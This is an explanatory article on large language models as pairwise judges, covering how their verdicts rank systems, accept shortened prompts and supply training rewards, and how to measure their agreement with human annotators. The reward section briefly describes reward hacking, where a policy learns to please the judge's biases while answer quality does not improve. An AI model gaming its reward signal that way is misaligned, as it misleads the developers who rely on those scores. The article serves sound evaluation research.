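# Using LLM pairwise judges as evaluation and reward signals: agreement with humans and ways they fail

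## What a pairwise judge does and what its verdicts are used for

A pairwise judge is a large language model (LLM) that reads two texts, usually answers to the same request, and states which is better. Its verdict is A, B or, if the instructions allow it, a tie. Many chatbot requests, such as for a travel blog post or advice about a debt, have no single correct answer that a program could check. People can compare the answers instead, but paying them to compare thousands is slow and expensive. An LLM judge makes each comparison in seconds.

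Verdicts have three uses. In evaluation, they are used to rank systems. As an acceptance signal, a verdict determines once whether to keep or reject a candidate, such as a shortened prompt. As a reward signal, verdicts are used to train another model, which learns to produce outputs the judge prefers.

### One comparison from start to finish

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an example that is easy to check by hand. The user asks for the total cost when Benjamin buys five copies of a science-fiction novel at $20 each, three copies of a history book at $30 each and two copies of a philosophy book at $45 each. Answer A gives $115 and Answer B gives $295.

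The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4, given a paragraph of instructions in ordinary English. The researchers asked it to act impartially and pick the assistant that better followed the user's instructions and answered the question, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It had to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. It had to write a short comparison first, then give its verdict as one letter in double square brackets: A, B, or C for a tie.

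GPT-4 calculated the three products correctly ($100, $90 and $90) but added them up to $295 instead of $280. It then called answer B accurate and returned B. When asked the same question separately, GPT-4 got $280, so the answers it was judging had misled it. The verdict is arguably defensible, since B's $295 is closer to the true total than A's $115, but GPT-4's reason for it is false, and anyone who stores only the letter will not notice the error.

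*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) still uses the instruction, almost word for word, as the prompt for its main experiment.

### Kinds of judge

A pointwise judge scores one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) writes this as r(x, y) = LM(x, y), where x is the instruction, y the answer and r the score. Sorting the scores gives an order of preference, so any pointwise judge can also be used as a pairwise one. Reward models, which developers train specifically to score text, work the same way. According to *JudgeBench* (2024), they score each response independently, and the response with the higher score is the preferred one.

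Pointwise judging requires fewer judgments than pairwise judging. Nine candidates need nine scores but 36 comparisons, because the number of pairs is n(n − 1)/2. However, pointwise scores are coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 assess 7,000 pairs of answers both ways. When it scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied, because it used only about 20 distinct values. When it compared the answers directly, 3.9% of the pairs tied. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) also found that both of its judges were more accurate at comparing than at scoring. The gap was wider for the stronger judge, whose scores clustered at 0 and 9.

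The judge in the bookstore example was reference-free, meaning that it had no correct or expected answer to compare the candidates with, as a reference-guided judge would. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve each problem independently, then added its solution to the judge's prompt. In a small test on mathematics questions, the number of times GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct fell from 14 out of 20 to 3 out of 20. References also helped outside mathematics in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), where they raised the average accuracy of 11 open models, used as pointwise judges and checked against human preferences, from 67.8% to 73.6%. However, most open-ended requests don't have a written reference.

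### Ties and win rate

A judge may return a tie because it finds the two answers equally good. The person running the judge may also ask twice, swapping the order of the answers, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. Zheng and colleagues adopted this rule because judges tend to favour one position. This second kind of tie means that the judge's verdict changed with the order of the answers.

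The win rate is the share of comparisons that one side wins, and it depends heavily on what happens to the ties. Sen, Kumar and Pradhan (2026), in *Closing the Social-Semantic Gap*, had a judge compare 121 pairs of answers, one from a user's full prompt and one from a shortened version. The judge returned 52 ties, 34 wins for the shortened prompt and 35 for the original. Those counts support four different figures for the shortened prompts:

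| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ties stay in the total but count as no win | 34 / 121 | 28.1% |
| Ties left out | 34 / 69 | 49.3% |
| Each tie counts as half a win | (34 + 26) / 121 | 49.6% |
| Net win rate: wins minus losses, over all comparisons | (34 − 35) / 121 | −0.8% |

The top row looks like a loss and the other rows look like ties. A win rate means little without the rule for counting ties.

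### Evaluation: ranking systems

The use of judges for ranking spread from the work of Zheng and colleagues. They built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better reply. They compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes and found that, excluding ties, the two agreed more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

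Of the uses of a judge's verdicts, ranking tolerates errors best, because a system's place depends on hundreds or thousands of verdicts and mistakes that fall evenly on all systems largely cancel out. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges, each of which decided 4,000 contests between nine systems. On single verdicts, their median agreement with human votes was a Cohen's kappa of 0.217 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but their median rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.667, which means that 30 of the 36 pairs of systems were in the same order in both rankings.

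That is still not a good ranking, because the median judge fell below the 0.8 threshold the study had set in advance. One judge scored just 0.167, ordering 21 of 36 pairs correctly when random guessing would average 18. Averaging reduces noise but doesn't correct a judge's consistent preference for one system's style.

### Acceptance: keeping or rejecting a shortened prompt

Prompt compression means shortening a model's input while keeping its answers as good. Models process text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the computation required grows with the number of tokens. In *LLMLingua*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) formally define the aim as making the distribution of a model's answers to the shortened prompt as close as possible to the distribution of its answers to the original. They measure the distance as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions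 are identical.

The compression ratio is the number of tokens kept divided by the number in the original, so a lower ratio means a shorter prompt. Jiang and colleagues call this the compression rate and use "compression ratio" for its inverse, so their "20x" is a ratio of 0.05 as defined here.

In one consumer complaint from Sen and colleagues' appendix, a customer of Banco Popular de Puerto Rico writes 106 words about a Visa card that never came. The bank says it sent the card and the card came back. The customer has confirmed the address, phoned customer service repeatedly without an answer, and visited the offices. The customer also says the card is needed urgently and apologises for the English. A small language model cut the complaint from about 143 tokens to 52, a ratio of 0.36. The short version keeps the bank, the missing card, the returned delivery, the confirmed address and the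 urgency. It drops the apology, which is padding, but also the unanswered calls and the visit.

One can check for damage from shortening a prompt by comparing the two prompts, or by running both through the same model and showing a judge the two answers. Comparing the prompts makes it clear that the short one omits the phone calls. Sen and colleagues compared the answers instead, with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answering and the larger Llama-3.3-70B judging. Given the full complaint, the model suggested trying customer service by email, online chat or social media. Given the short one, it left out those options and suggested contacting customer service again and perhaps visiting a branch, both of which the customer had already tried. The judge gave each answer 14 points out of 15 and rated their equivalence 4 out of 5.

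In another case from the same appendix, someone going through a divorce disputes a $91 collection fee on a medical bill and mentions college-aged children, whose number is blanked out in the public database. The small model filled in "four kids". The two answers still earned 14 points each and a full 5 for equivalence, because neither mentions the children. The made-up number is harmless when the question is about a fee, but would not be if the user next asked about child support.

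Comparing answers thus tests what the user receives, but only for the one answer the model wrote. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so even two runs of the same prompt differ. Sen and colleagues attribute several of their largest score gaps to this randomness combined with the answering model's sensitivity to wording, and a single pair of answers is not enough to distinguish such a gap from real loss. Comparing texts avoids this problem and requires no answers, but the judge has to guess which omissions matter. *Towards Efficient Large Language Reasoning Models via Extreme-Ratio Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2026) used text comparison for a related task, shortening a model's written-out reasoning. Its judges saw two shortened versions for the same problem and had to check whether the logic of the original solution was preserved.

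Deciding whether to accept a shortened prompt requires a more reliable judge than ranking does, because each decision concerns one prompt and other verdicts can't offset a mistake. Overlooked differences also favor acceptance. A shortened prompt is kept if its answer is equally good, so a judge that misses a difference returns a tie and the faulty prompt is accepted.

Landesberg's results on a related decision, picking the best of four answers to one prompt, illustrate the gap. Across 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. But choosing by those scores achieved only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have made over a random one. Much of the correlation came from prompts where all four answers were good or all were poor, which doesn't help in choosing among the four. Among answers to the same prompt,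 the correlation was only 0.27.

### Reward: training on verdicts

Training on a model's verdicts goes back to *Constitutional AI*, by Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic. They gave a language model a conversation, two possible responses labelled (A) and (B), and a written principle, such as choosing the less harmful response. The probabilities the model assigned to the two letters became the label. They then trained a preference model on 182,831 of these comparisons, together with human judgements of helpfulness. The preference model scored single responses, and the assistant was trained with those scores as the reward, so it learned from the pairwise verdicts only indirectly.

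In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy) writes an answer, a judge or reward model gives it a numerical reward, and the training program adjusts the policy to make high-reward answers more likely. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the policy writes several answers to the same prompt. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, and it sets how strongly training pushes towards or away from that answer. Suppose a judge compares four answers in all six pairings, and they win three, two, one and none of their three matches. If their win rates of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0 are used as rewards, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.37, so the advantages are roughly +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If all four answers had received the same reward,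 every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt.

Pairwise comparisons suit GRPO because, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a completion's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with its peers. A pairwise judge measures this directly, while a pointwise judge often gives the whole group similar scores. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the win rate over all pairings as one of its rewards. That takes 28 comparisons for eight answers per prompt, so it also tried knockout tournaments, each of which takes only seven comparisons for eight answers. A prompt in *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead has the judge compare each new answer with one fixed reference answer, which takes one comparison per answer.

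Reward is the most demanding use of a judge's verdicts because the policy adapts to the judge. If the judge favours a confident tone, this adds some error to a ranking, but in training it teaches the policy to write more confident answers. In the extreme case, known as reward hacking, the verdicts improve while the quality of the answers does not. The policy's texts also become less like those used to check the judge. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges this problem for reward models and describes retraining the reward model as the policy changes. Landesberg's strict audit covers only a fixed judge choosing once, not repeated optimisation.

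A project can use verdicts for both training and evaluation, and it then matters whether the same judge does both. In *GOPO* (2026), a reward model supplied the training signal and GPT-5, as a pairwise judge, compared the finished models. In Yang and colleagues' main experiments, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both supplied the rewards and graded the results. The main scores therefore can't show whether the answers improved or just became better fitted to that judge, though Yang and colleagues report that the method also works with other judges, which is some reassurance.

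## How to measure agreement between a judge and human annotators

Whether a judge is good enough for any of these uses depends first on how often it agrees with people on the kind of pairs it will judge. Measuring this requires human labels for a few hundred pairs, a rule for counting ties, and a comparison with how often people agree with each other.

### Collecting human labels

The answer pairs should be a random sample from the task the judge will perform. To validate a judge that compares answers to full and shortened prompts, a team would shorten real prompts to the planned compression ratio and collect answers to both versions. For a judge that will supply rewards, the answers should come from the model about to be trained. A good score on a public benchmark is weak evidence that a judge will do well on a different task. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026)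 compared 21 judges, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness.

At least three people should label each pair independently, with the same question and options as the judge, including a tie if the judge can return one. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend three because two annotators provide no consensus and only show which of them the judge resembles more. Three annotators can still split evenly between A, B and tie, so the team should decide how to handle this case before it sees the labels, such as by recording a tie or asking a fourth person. If only one expert is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting some less expert annotators and checking whether their labels or the judge's are closer to the expert's.

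The next step is to measure how well the annotators agree with each other, because a judge's score means little without that figure. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers, and the average correlation between any two of them was 0.967. Disagreement among the annotators therefore can't explain why the study's two judges had correlations of only 0.275 and 0.340 with the human average. People usually agree much less about which of two chatbot answers they prefer. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror et al., 2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28 among the human annotators of MultiPref, a public set of such preferences (as with Cohen's kappa, 0 is chance). A team can fix agreement this low if it results from unclear instructions or unsuitable annotators, but not if people want different things.

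### Running the judge

The judge should see every pair twice, once in each order. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which its verdict changes. A team that records changed verdicts as ties should also report the flip rate, so that readers can tell them from real ties.

Repeating the same order several times checks the judge's stability instead. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, with caching off so that the software can't return a stored verdict. Stable verdicts can still be wrong. Tiwari's LLaMA-3-8B judge, the one with the correlation of 0.275, gave exactly the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers.

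Agreement should be reported on pairs that nobody used while writing the judge's prompt, because rewriting the prompt until the judge agrees with the labels partly fits it to those particular labels. One judge agreed with humans on 80% of its tuning set but only 51.9% of the full set. The simplest protection is to split the labelled pairs at random before drafting the judge's prompt, keep pairs from the same source prompt on the same side of the split, and use the held-out side only once.

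### Agreement rate and ties

The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which the judge and the human give the same label. Suppose the human majority chooses A for 80 pairs, B for 80 and a tie for 40. The judge never returns a tie. It matches the human majority on 68 of the 80 A pairs and 68 of the 80 B pairs, and it splits the 40 ties evenly between A and B.

| Human label | Judge: A | Judge: B | Total |
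|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| B | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Tie | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The same verdicts can correctly be reported as 85% agreement (136 of 160 pairs) if pairs that humans rated as ties are excluded, or 68% (136 of 200) if they are included. The second figure is lower because a judge that never declares a tie gets every one of those pairs wrong.

Some judges rarely declare ties. *MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) used three judges to compare replies to people seeking emotional support, and ran each judge three times with the replies in each order. Ties were at most 0.4% in every comparison between two systems.

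A team can also leave out the judge's own ties, which inflates agreement for a judge that returns a tie whenever the choice is hard. Suppose another judge returns a tie on 60 of the 160 decided pairs and agrees with the humans on 95 of the other 100. Its agreement is 95% if its ties are excluded and 59% if they count as misses. Anyone who reports the 95% should add that the judge picked a winner in only 63% of the pairs.

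### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Two raters who assign labels at random will still agree on some pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the humans and the judge would agree if each kept its own mix of labels but assigned them without looking at the content. It equals the humans' share of each label multiplied by the judge's share of that label, summed over all labels.

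On the 160 decided pairs, the humans and the judge each choose A half the time and B the other half. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.70. On all 200 pairs, the humans' shares of A, B and tie are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the judge's are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Chance agreement is 0.4, so kappa is (0.68 − 0.4) / 0.6, or about 0.47.

A report could therefore truthfully give this judge an agreement rate of 85% and a kappa of 0.47. The correction for chance accounts for 15 of the 38 points between the two figures, and ties account for the other 23. Ties may also have widened the gaps of 34 to 41 points that Norman and colleagues found on MT-Bench and attributed to chance agreement. Their agreement rate leaves out human ties, while their kappa apparently covers all three labels. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at one third, so 85% agreement would mean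 a kappa of 0.775. They report 0.48, so ties probably explain much of the gap.

Kappa also depends on the mix of labels. If the better answer is always in position A, the human label is always A, so chance agreement equals observed agreement and kappa is zero for any judge that makes even one mistake. RewardBench, a set of answer pairs for testing judges and reward models, has this problem when loaded with its standard code, which puts every preferred answer first. Norman and colleagues avoided it by randomising the positions.

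Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average disagreement between two labels for the same item. Expected disagreement is the average disagreement between two labels drawn at random from all raters' labels pooled together. Kappa instead uses each rater's label frequencies separately. In the example, the pool of 400 labels is 45% A, 45% B and 10% ties, so two random labels differ with probability 1 − (0.45² + 0.45² + 0.1²) = 0.585. The judge and humans differ on 32% of the pairs, so alpha is 1 − 0.32 / 0.585, or about 0.45.

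Alpha works with any number of annotators, even if each labels only some of the pairs, so it can measure both human–human and judge–human agreement. It can also treat some disagreements as worse than others. If A, tie and B are scored 1, 0 and −1 and disagreement is the squared difference between scores, mistaking A for B counts as 4 and mistaking either for a tie counts as 1. The observed disagreement is then (24 × 4 + 40 × 1) / 200 = 0.68 and the expected disagreement is 1.8. Alpha rises from 0.45 to 0.62 on the same verdicts because a guess on a tied pair now counts as a small error. Two kappas or alphas are comparable only if both treat ties in the same way.

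### How many pairs to label

An agreement rate from a sample needs a confidence interval. A simple method is to add two agreements and two disagreements to the counts and apply the formula p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n). For 136 agreements in 160 pairs, p becomes 138 / 164, or 84.1%, and the 95% interval runs from 78.6% to 89.7%. A team that requires at least 80% agreement can't yet be sure that this judge meets the requirement.

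At an agreement rate of around 85%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way with 50 pairs, 7 with 100, 5 with 200 and 3.5 with 400. If the agreement rate excludes ties, only decided pairs count toward the sample size, so when a fifth of the pairs are ties, a team has to label 250 to get 200 decided ones.

The usual way to get a 95% confidence interval for kappa or alpha is the bootstrap. One draws 200 pairs at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recomputes the statistic. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. For the kappa of 0.47, it is roughly 0.38 to 0.56. Tiwari used 5,000 resamples, and even with 300 answers the interval around the correlation of 0.275 was still wide, from 0.145 to 0.405. If several pairs come from one prompt, resampling whole prompts is better, since a judge that misreads a prompt may get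 all the pairs from that prompt wrong.

### Why a judge can match the majority better than people match each other

A judge can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each pair has one better answer and each annotator picks it 80% of the time, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. The majority of three annotators is right more often than a single annotator, in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of pairs, because two annotators can outvote one who is wrong.

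A judge that is also right 80% of the time will match this majority in 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104, or about 74%, of pairs. That is six points higher than the annotators' agreement with each other, although the judge is no more accurate than any of them. The majority is easier to match than a single annotator because it is less noisy.

A judge can also exceed the human agreement figure because it is more accurate than a single annotator. A judge that is right 90% of the time agrees with a single annotator on 74% of pairs, while another human agrees on 68%. To tell the two cases apart, a team should compare the judge with single annotators, just as it compares the annotators with each other.

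Comparing each annotator with the majority introduces the opposite error, because the annotator's own vote counts toward that majority. In the example, annotators match the majority in 84% of pairs. An equally skilled judge, whose vote isn't counted, would match it in 74% and so look ten points worse.

### Comparing the judge with a left-out annotator

The alternative annotator test (alt-test) by Calderon and colleagues removes this advantage. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the judge and that annotator each agree with the remaining annotators.

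The method leaves out one annotator at a time. On each item, it scores both the judge and the left-out annotator by the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as they did. The higher score wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both. Suppose three annotators say A, A and B, and the judge says A. With the third annotator left out, the other two both said A, so the judge scores 1, the annotator scores 0 and only the judge wins. With the first left out, the remaining labels are A and B, so the judge and the annotator each score 0.5 and both win.

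Averaging over the items gives a win share for the judge and one for the annotator. The judge beats the annotator if its share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin, ε, which allows for the judge's lower cost. The test statistic is t = (d − ε) / (s / √n), where d is the annotator's share minus the judge's, s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences and n is the number of items. A strongly negative t is evidence for the judge. The team repeats this for every annotator, corrects for multiple tests, and accepts the judge if it beats at least half of them. The t-test needs at least 30 items per annotator, and 50 to 100 are usually enough.

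On 120 MT-Bench comparisons with expert labels, two experts agreed 66% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o matched the majority 68% of the time. Despite these similar rates, GPT-4o beat none of the three experts in the alt-test, even with a margin of 0.2. This result is noisy because the comparisons had only about two labels each on average, so leaving one expert out often left a single label to compare against. When Calderon and colleagues repeated the test on random samples of 100 items and asked GPT-4o to reason before answering, it beat 40% of the experts on average, still less than half.

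The outcome depends heavily on the margin ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. In their experiments, nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when the margin was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05. A team should therefore choose the margin before running the test. The suggested margin is largest for experts because their time is expensive, but a smaller one is safer when mistakes in their work could be serious.

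The alt-test also needs each annotator to label enough of the same items. Crowd workers often label only a few items each, and many datasets don't record who gave which label. Omar and colleagues designed the AltRA-Test for this situation. The test draws three human labels for each item and computes alpha, then replaces one of the three with the judge's label and recomputes it. It repeats this on many bootstrap samples. The judge passes if alpha falls by less than 0.1 × (1 − human alpha) in at least 95% of the samples. MultiPref has a human alpha of 0.28, so the fall must be less than 0.072.

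Omar and colleagues ran simulations in which they knew the correct labels. With 100 items, the test accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the humans, and with 200 items it accepted 98%. It accepted fewer than 5% of the less accurate judges. They could also check the test on one real dataset of images with known labels. There it accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a human, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations.

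When human alpha is below 0.1, even a judge that assigns labels at random can pass the test, so Omar and colleagues advise using it only when human alpha is at least 0.2. No test against human labels can detect errors that the judge shares with the humans. For example, if both prefer a fluent answer and overlook a missing fact, the test counts their shared error as agreement.

### Correcting a reported win rate

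Even a judge with high agreement can report the wrong win rate. Suppose a team compares a new system with an old one and, for now, that there are no ties. Let W be the share of pairs in which humans prefer the new system and R the share in which the judge does. Among the pairs where humans prefer the new system, the judge agrees with them at a rate of q₁. Among those where humans prefer the old one, it agrees at a rate of q₀. Then:

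R = W × q₁ + (1 − W) × (1 − q₀)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) analyse this bias in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* for judges that mark single answers as correct or incorrect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the bias applies equally to win rates.

The judge in the worked example is right in 85% of both kinds of pair. If humans prefer the new system in 70% of pairs, the judge prefers it in 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 64%, which understates its lead. When the two rates differ, the judge's results can also show a lead that doesn't exist. For example, if the judge favors the new system's style, q₁ might be 90% and q₀ 70%. The new system would then win 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of comparisons with an equally good system. The team should therefore calculate the two rates by system, not by position.

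Solving the equation for W gives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

W = (R + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)

The correction turns the 64% back into 70% and the 60% back into 50%. It requires q₁ + q₀ > 1, meaning that the judge does better than chance.

The corrected figure is less certain than the reported one because the team has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from human labels. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance as

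[R(1 − R) / n + (1 − W)² × q₀(1 − q₀) / m₀ + W² × q₁(1 − q₁) / m₁] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²

where n is the number of pairs that only the judge has labelled, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human-labelled pairs behind q₁ and q₀. Suppose the 64% comes from 1,000 verdicts and the two rates of 85% come from 80 human-labelled pairs each. The ordinary interval around the reported figure is 61% to 67%, which excludes the true value of 70%. Lee and colleagues' interval, which includes adjustments for small samples, is 61% to 81%.

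More verdicts from the judge would barely narrow the margin, which would still be almost 9 points either way with an unlimited number. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 460 human labels if the team divided them equally between the two kinds of pair, or 400 if 280 of them were for pairs that the new system won. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with about ten labels for each kind of pair and using the first estimates to decide how to divide the rest.

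Human labels alone sometimes give a more precise estimate than the corrected judge. If 160 randomly chosen pairs from these same two systems had human labels, the human win rate would have a margin of error of about 7 points, which is smaller than the corrected judge's. The correction is more useful when the judge is more accurate, or when one set of human labels can be reused for many comparisons. Reuse requires the judge to make errors at the same rates on the new systems. The correction still works if the new systems win more or less often, but not if, for example, they write longer answers and the judge favours length.

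Ties complicate the correction because a judge that never returns a tie gives only one win rate, which isn't enough to work out both the true win rate and the tie rate. If the judge's errors are symmetric and it splits ties evenly, as in the worked example, the formula gives the win rate with each tie counted as half a win. With 50% wins, 30% losses and 20% ties, the judge reports 57%, and the correction returns 60%. If the judge gives most tied pairs to one system, the team also has to measure that tendency on human-labelled ties and estimate how common ties are.

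## How well judges agree with humans, by kind of task

The 2023 result that made LLM judges standard came from general chat questions. On other tasks, agreement with people ranges from nearly perfect to no better than guessing. Agreement tends to be higher when one answer is much better than the other, when the judge can check which answer is correct, and when people agree among themselves.

### Chat answers: the 2023 result

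Zheng and colleagues had six models answer the 80 MT-Bench questions, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no training in following instructions. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers and cast about 3,000 votes. The researchers measured how often GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person, and how often two randomly chosen people agreed with each other. Both figures use individual votes, which are harder to match than a majority vote because they aren't averaged.

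| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| First question, ties counted | 66% | 63% |
| First question, ties left out | 85% | 81% |
| Follow-up question, ties counted | 66% | 67% |
| Follow-up question, ties left out | 85% | 82% |

The 85% agreement on the first question covers only 859 of 1,343 comparisons. In the rest, GPT-4 or the person called a tie, or GPT-4's verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped.

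Leaving out ties also hides differences between judges. On 3,000 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with the voter 87% of the time without ties, and the weaker GPT-3.5 agreed 83%. With ties counted, the figures were 64% and 54%. GPT-3.5 gave fewer firm verdicts than GPT-4, so excluding ties removed most of the gap between them.

Agreement also depended on how much better one model was than the other. GPT-4 and the human voters agreed on about 70% of the decided pairs when the two models had similar win rates, and on nearly all of them when one model was far better. A team that compares two versions of one system, or answers to a full and a shortened prompt, will probably see agreement closer to 70%.

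When someone disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its judgment. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of the disagreements were therefore close calls or oversights by the person, though people may also change a correct vote because an explanation is fluent.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons), JudgeBench (350) and RewardBench (2,981). They collected about 541,000 judgments, including those from repeat runs and a bias audit. The table shows Cohen's kappa for the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring judges, and for three successive OpenAI models.

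| Benchmark | Lowest | Highest | GPT-4o (May 2024) | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.376 | 0.511 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 0.457 |
| RewardBench | 0.616 | 0.898 | 0.745 | 0.809 | 0.879 |
| JudgeBench | 0.271 | 0.875 | 0.309 | 0.487 | 0.606 |

Kappa nearly doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, but barely changed on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, probably because the human voters disagree with each other. If chance agreement on MT-Bench is one third, as Norman and colleagues assume, the 63% to 67% agreement between two people in the 2023 study corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 to 0.50. The better judges already score in that range, so MT-Bench can hardly show which of them is best.

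The choice of benchmark therefore changes the ranking. Eleven of the 21 judges move by at least four places from one benchmark to another. MiniMax M2.7 ranks 17th on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench, while DeepSeek V3.2 ranks third on MT-Bench and 13th on JudgeBench. Sampling error explains some of this movement. On MT-Bench it is about ±0.03, nearly the gap between fifth place (0.465) and 17th (0.430). On JudgeBench it can reach 0.1, but the judges' scores span 0.6, so sampling error doesn't explain the broad order there.

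Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning to keep the comparison even, so the results may understate how well reasoning models can judge answers to JudgeBench's mathematics and coding problems.

One paper calls the gap between agreement rate and kappa "kappa deflation", but on MT-Bench most of the gap probably comes from ties, which the paper apparently counts in kappa but not in the agreement rate. GPT-4's 66% agreement rate from 2023, which counts ties, corresponds to a kappa of 0.49, well within the range of kappas for the 21 judges.

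On MT-Bench, judges agree with humans 83% of the time on average, but correcting for chance lowers that score by an average of 39 points. With chance agreement at one third, the correction should lower it by half the disagreement rate, or about 8 points. On RewardBench, where every pair has a preferred answer, the average drop is only 10 points. The drop on MT-Bench mostly means that judges match people well when people have a clear preference and badly when people call a tie.

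### Tasks with checkable answers

Judges agree with humans most when an answer is either right or wrong and the judge can tell which. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and three graduate annotators labeled how fully models' answers recalled certain facts. The judge's labels matched the annotators' in 90% to 93% of cases (kappa 0.82 to 0.88), and both ranked the four tested models in the same order.

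*Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) reports similar results for deciding whether two records describe the same thing. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a kappa of 0.871 with the consensus of two annotators, whose kappa with each other was 0.902. Even the small GPT-4o-mini reached 0.743. Neither study had the judge choose the better of two answers, so the figures show how well judges check facts and matches, which is only part of a pairwise judge's work.

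Even when one answer is verifiably correct, a judge may not be able to tell which one it is. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open-weight judges, many of them small, on eight sets of answer pairs. On JudgeBench, the judges picked the correct answer 54.5% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.6% in Norman and colleagues' tests.

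Agreement also drops sharply when the better answer looks worse. One of the eight sets was the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the more attractive answer in each pair is the wrong choice. The 50 judges agreed with the human labels on only 45.6% of these pairs, and 36 of them did worse than random guessing. On an easier set, the median judge reached 89%.

The models often contained the information needed to pick the answer humans preferred, but their verdicts didn't reflect it. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small classifier on the judges' internal activations, and it picked the human-preferred answer in 84.6% of the LLMBar pairs. After they removed the influence of length and other surface features, it was still right in 68.6%. A judge's low agreement with humans on such pairs therefore doesn't prove that a model of that size can't tell the answers apart.

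### Tasks that need expertise

Web development combines checkable requirements with questions of taste. For *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) collected 654 requests, such as one for a book review page, each with two web pages built by different models. Annotators with software engineering backgrounds compared the pages and chose a winner or called a tie. The best judge, GPT-4.1, matched their labels 70.3% of the time, with ties counted, and Claude 4 Sonnet matched them 70.2% of the time. Human experts reached 84.6%.

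The gap arises partly because the judges saw the code and a screenshot of the opening page but couldn't use the page. In a separate test of 502 single features, GPT-4.1 read the code and recognised 90% of the working features, but 28% of the features it passed did not work. An agent that clicked through the pages passed fewer broken features but missed more working ones, often because it failed to operate the page. Judges also read requirements too literally. One judge rejected a page whose row of rating stars was labelled "Presentation" when the request said "Demonstration".

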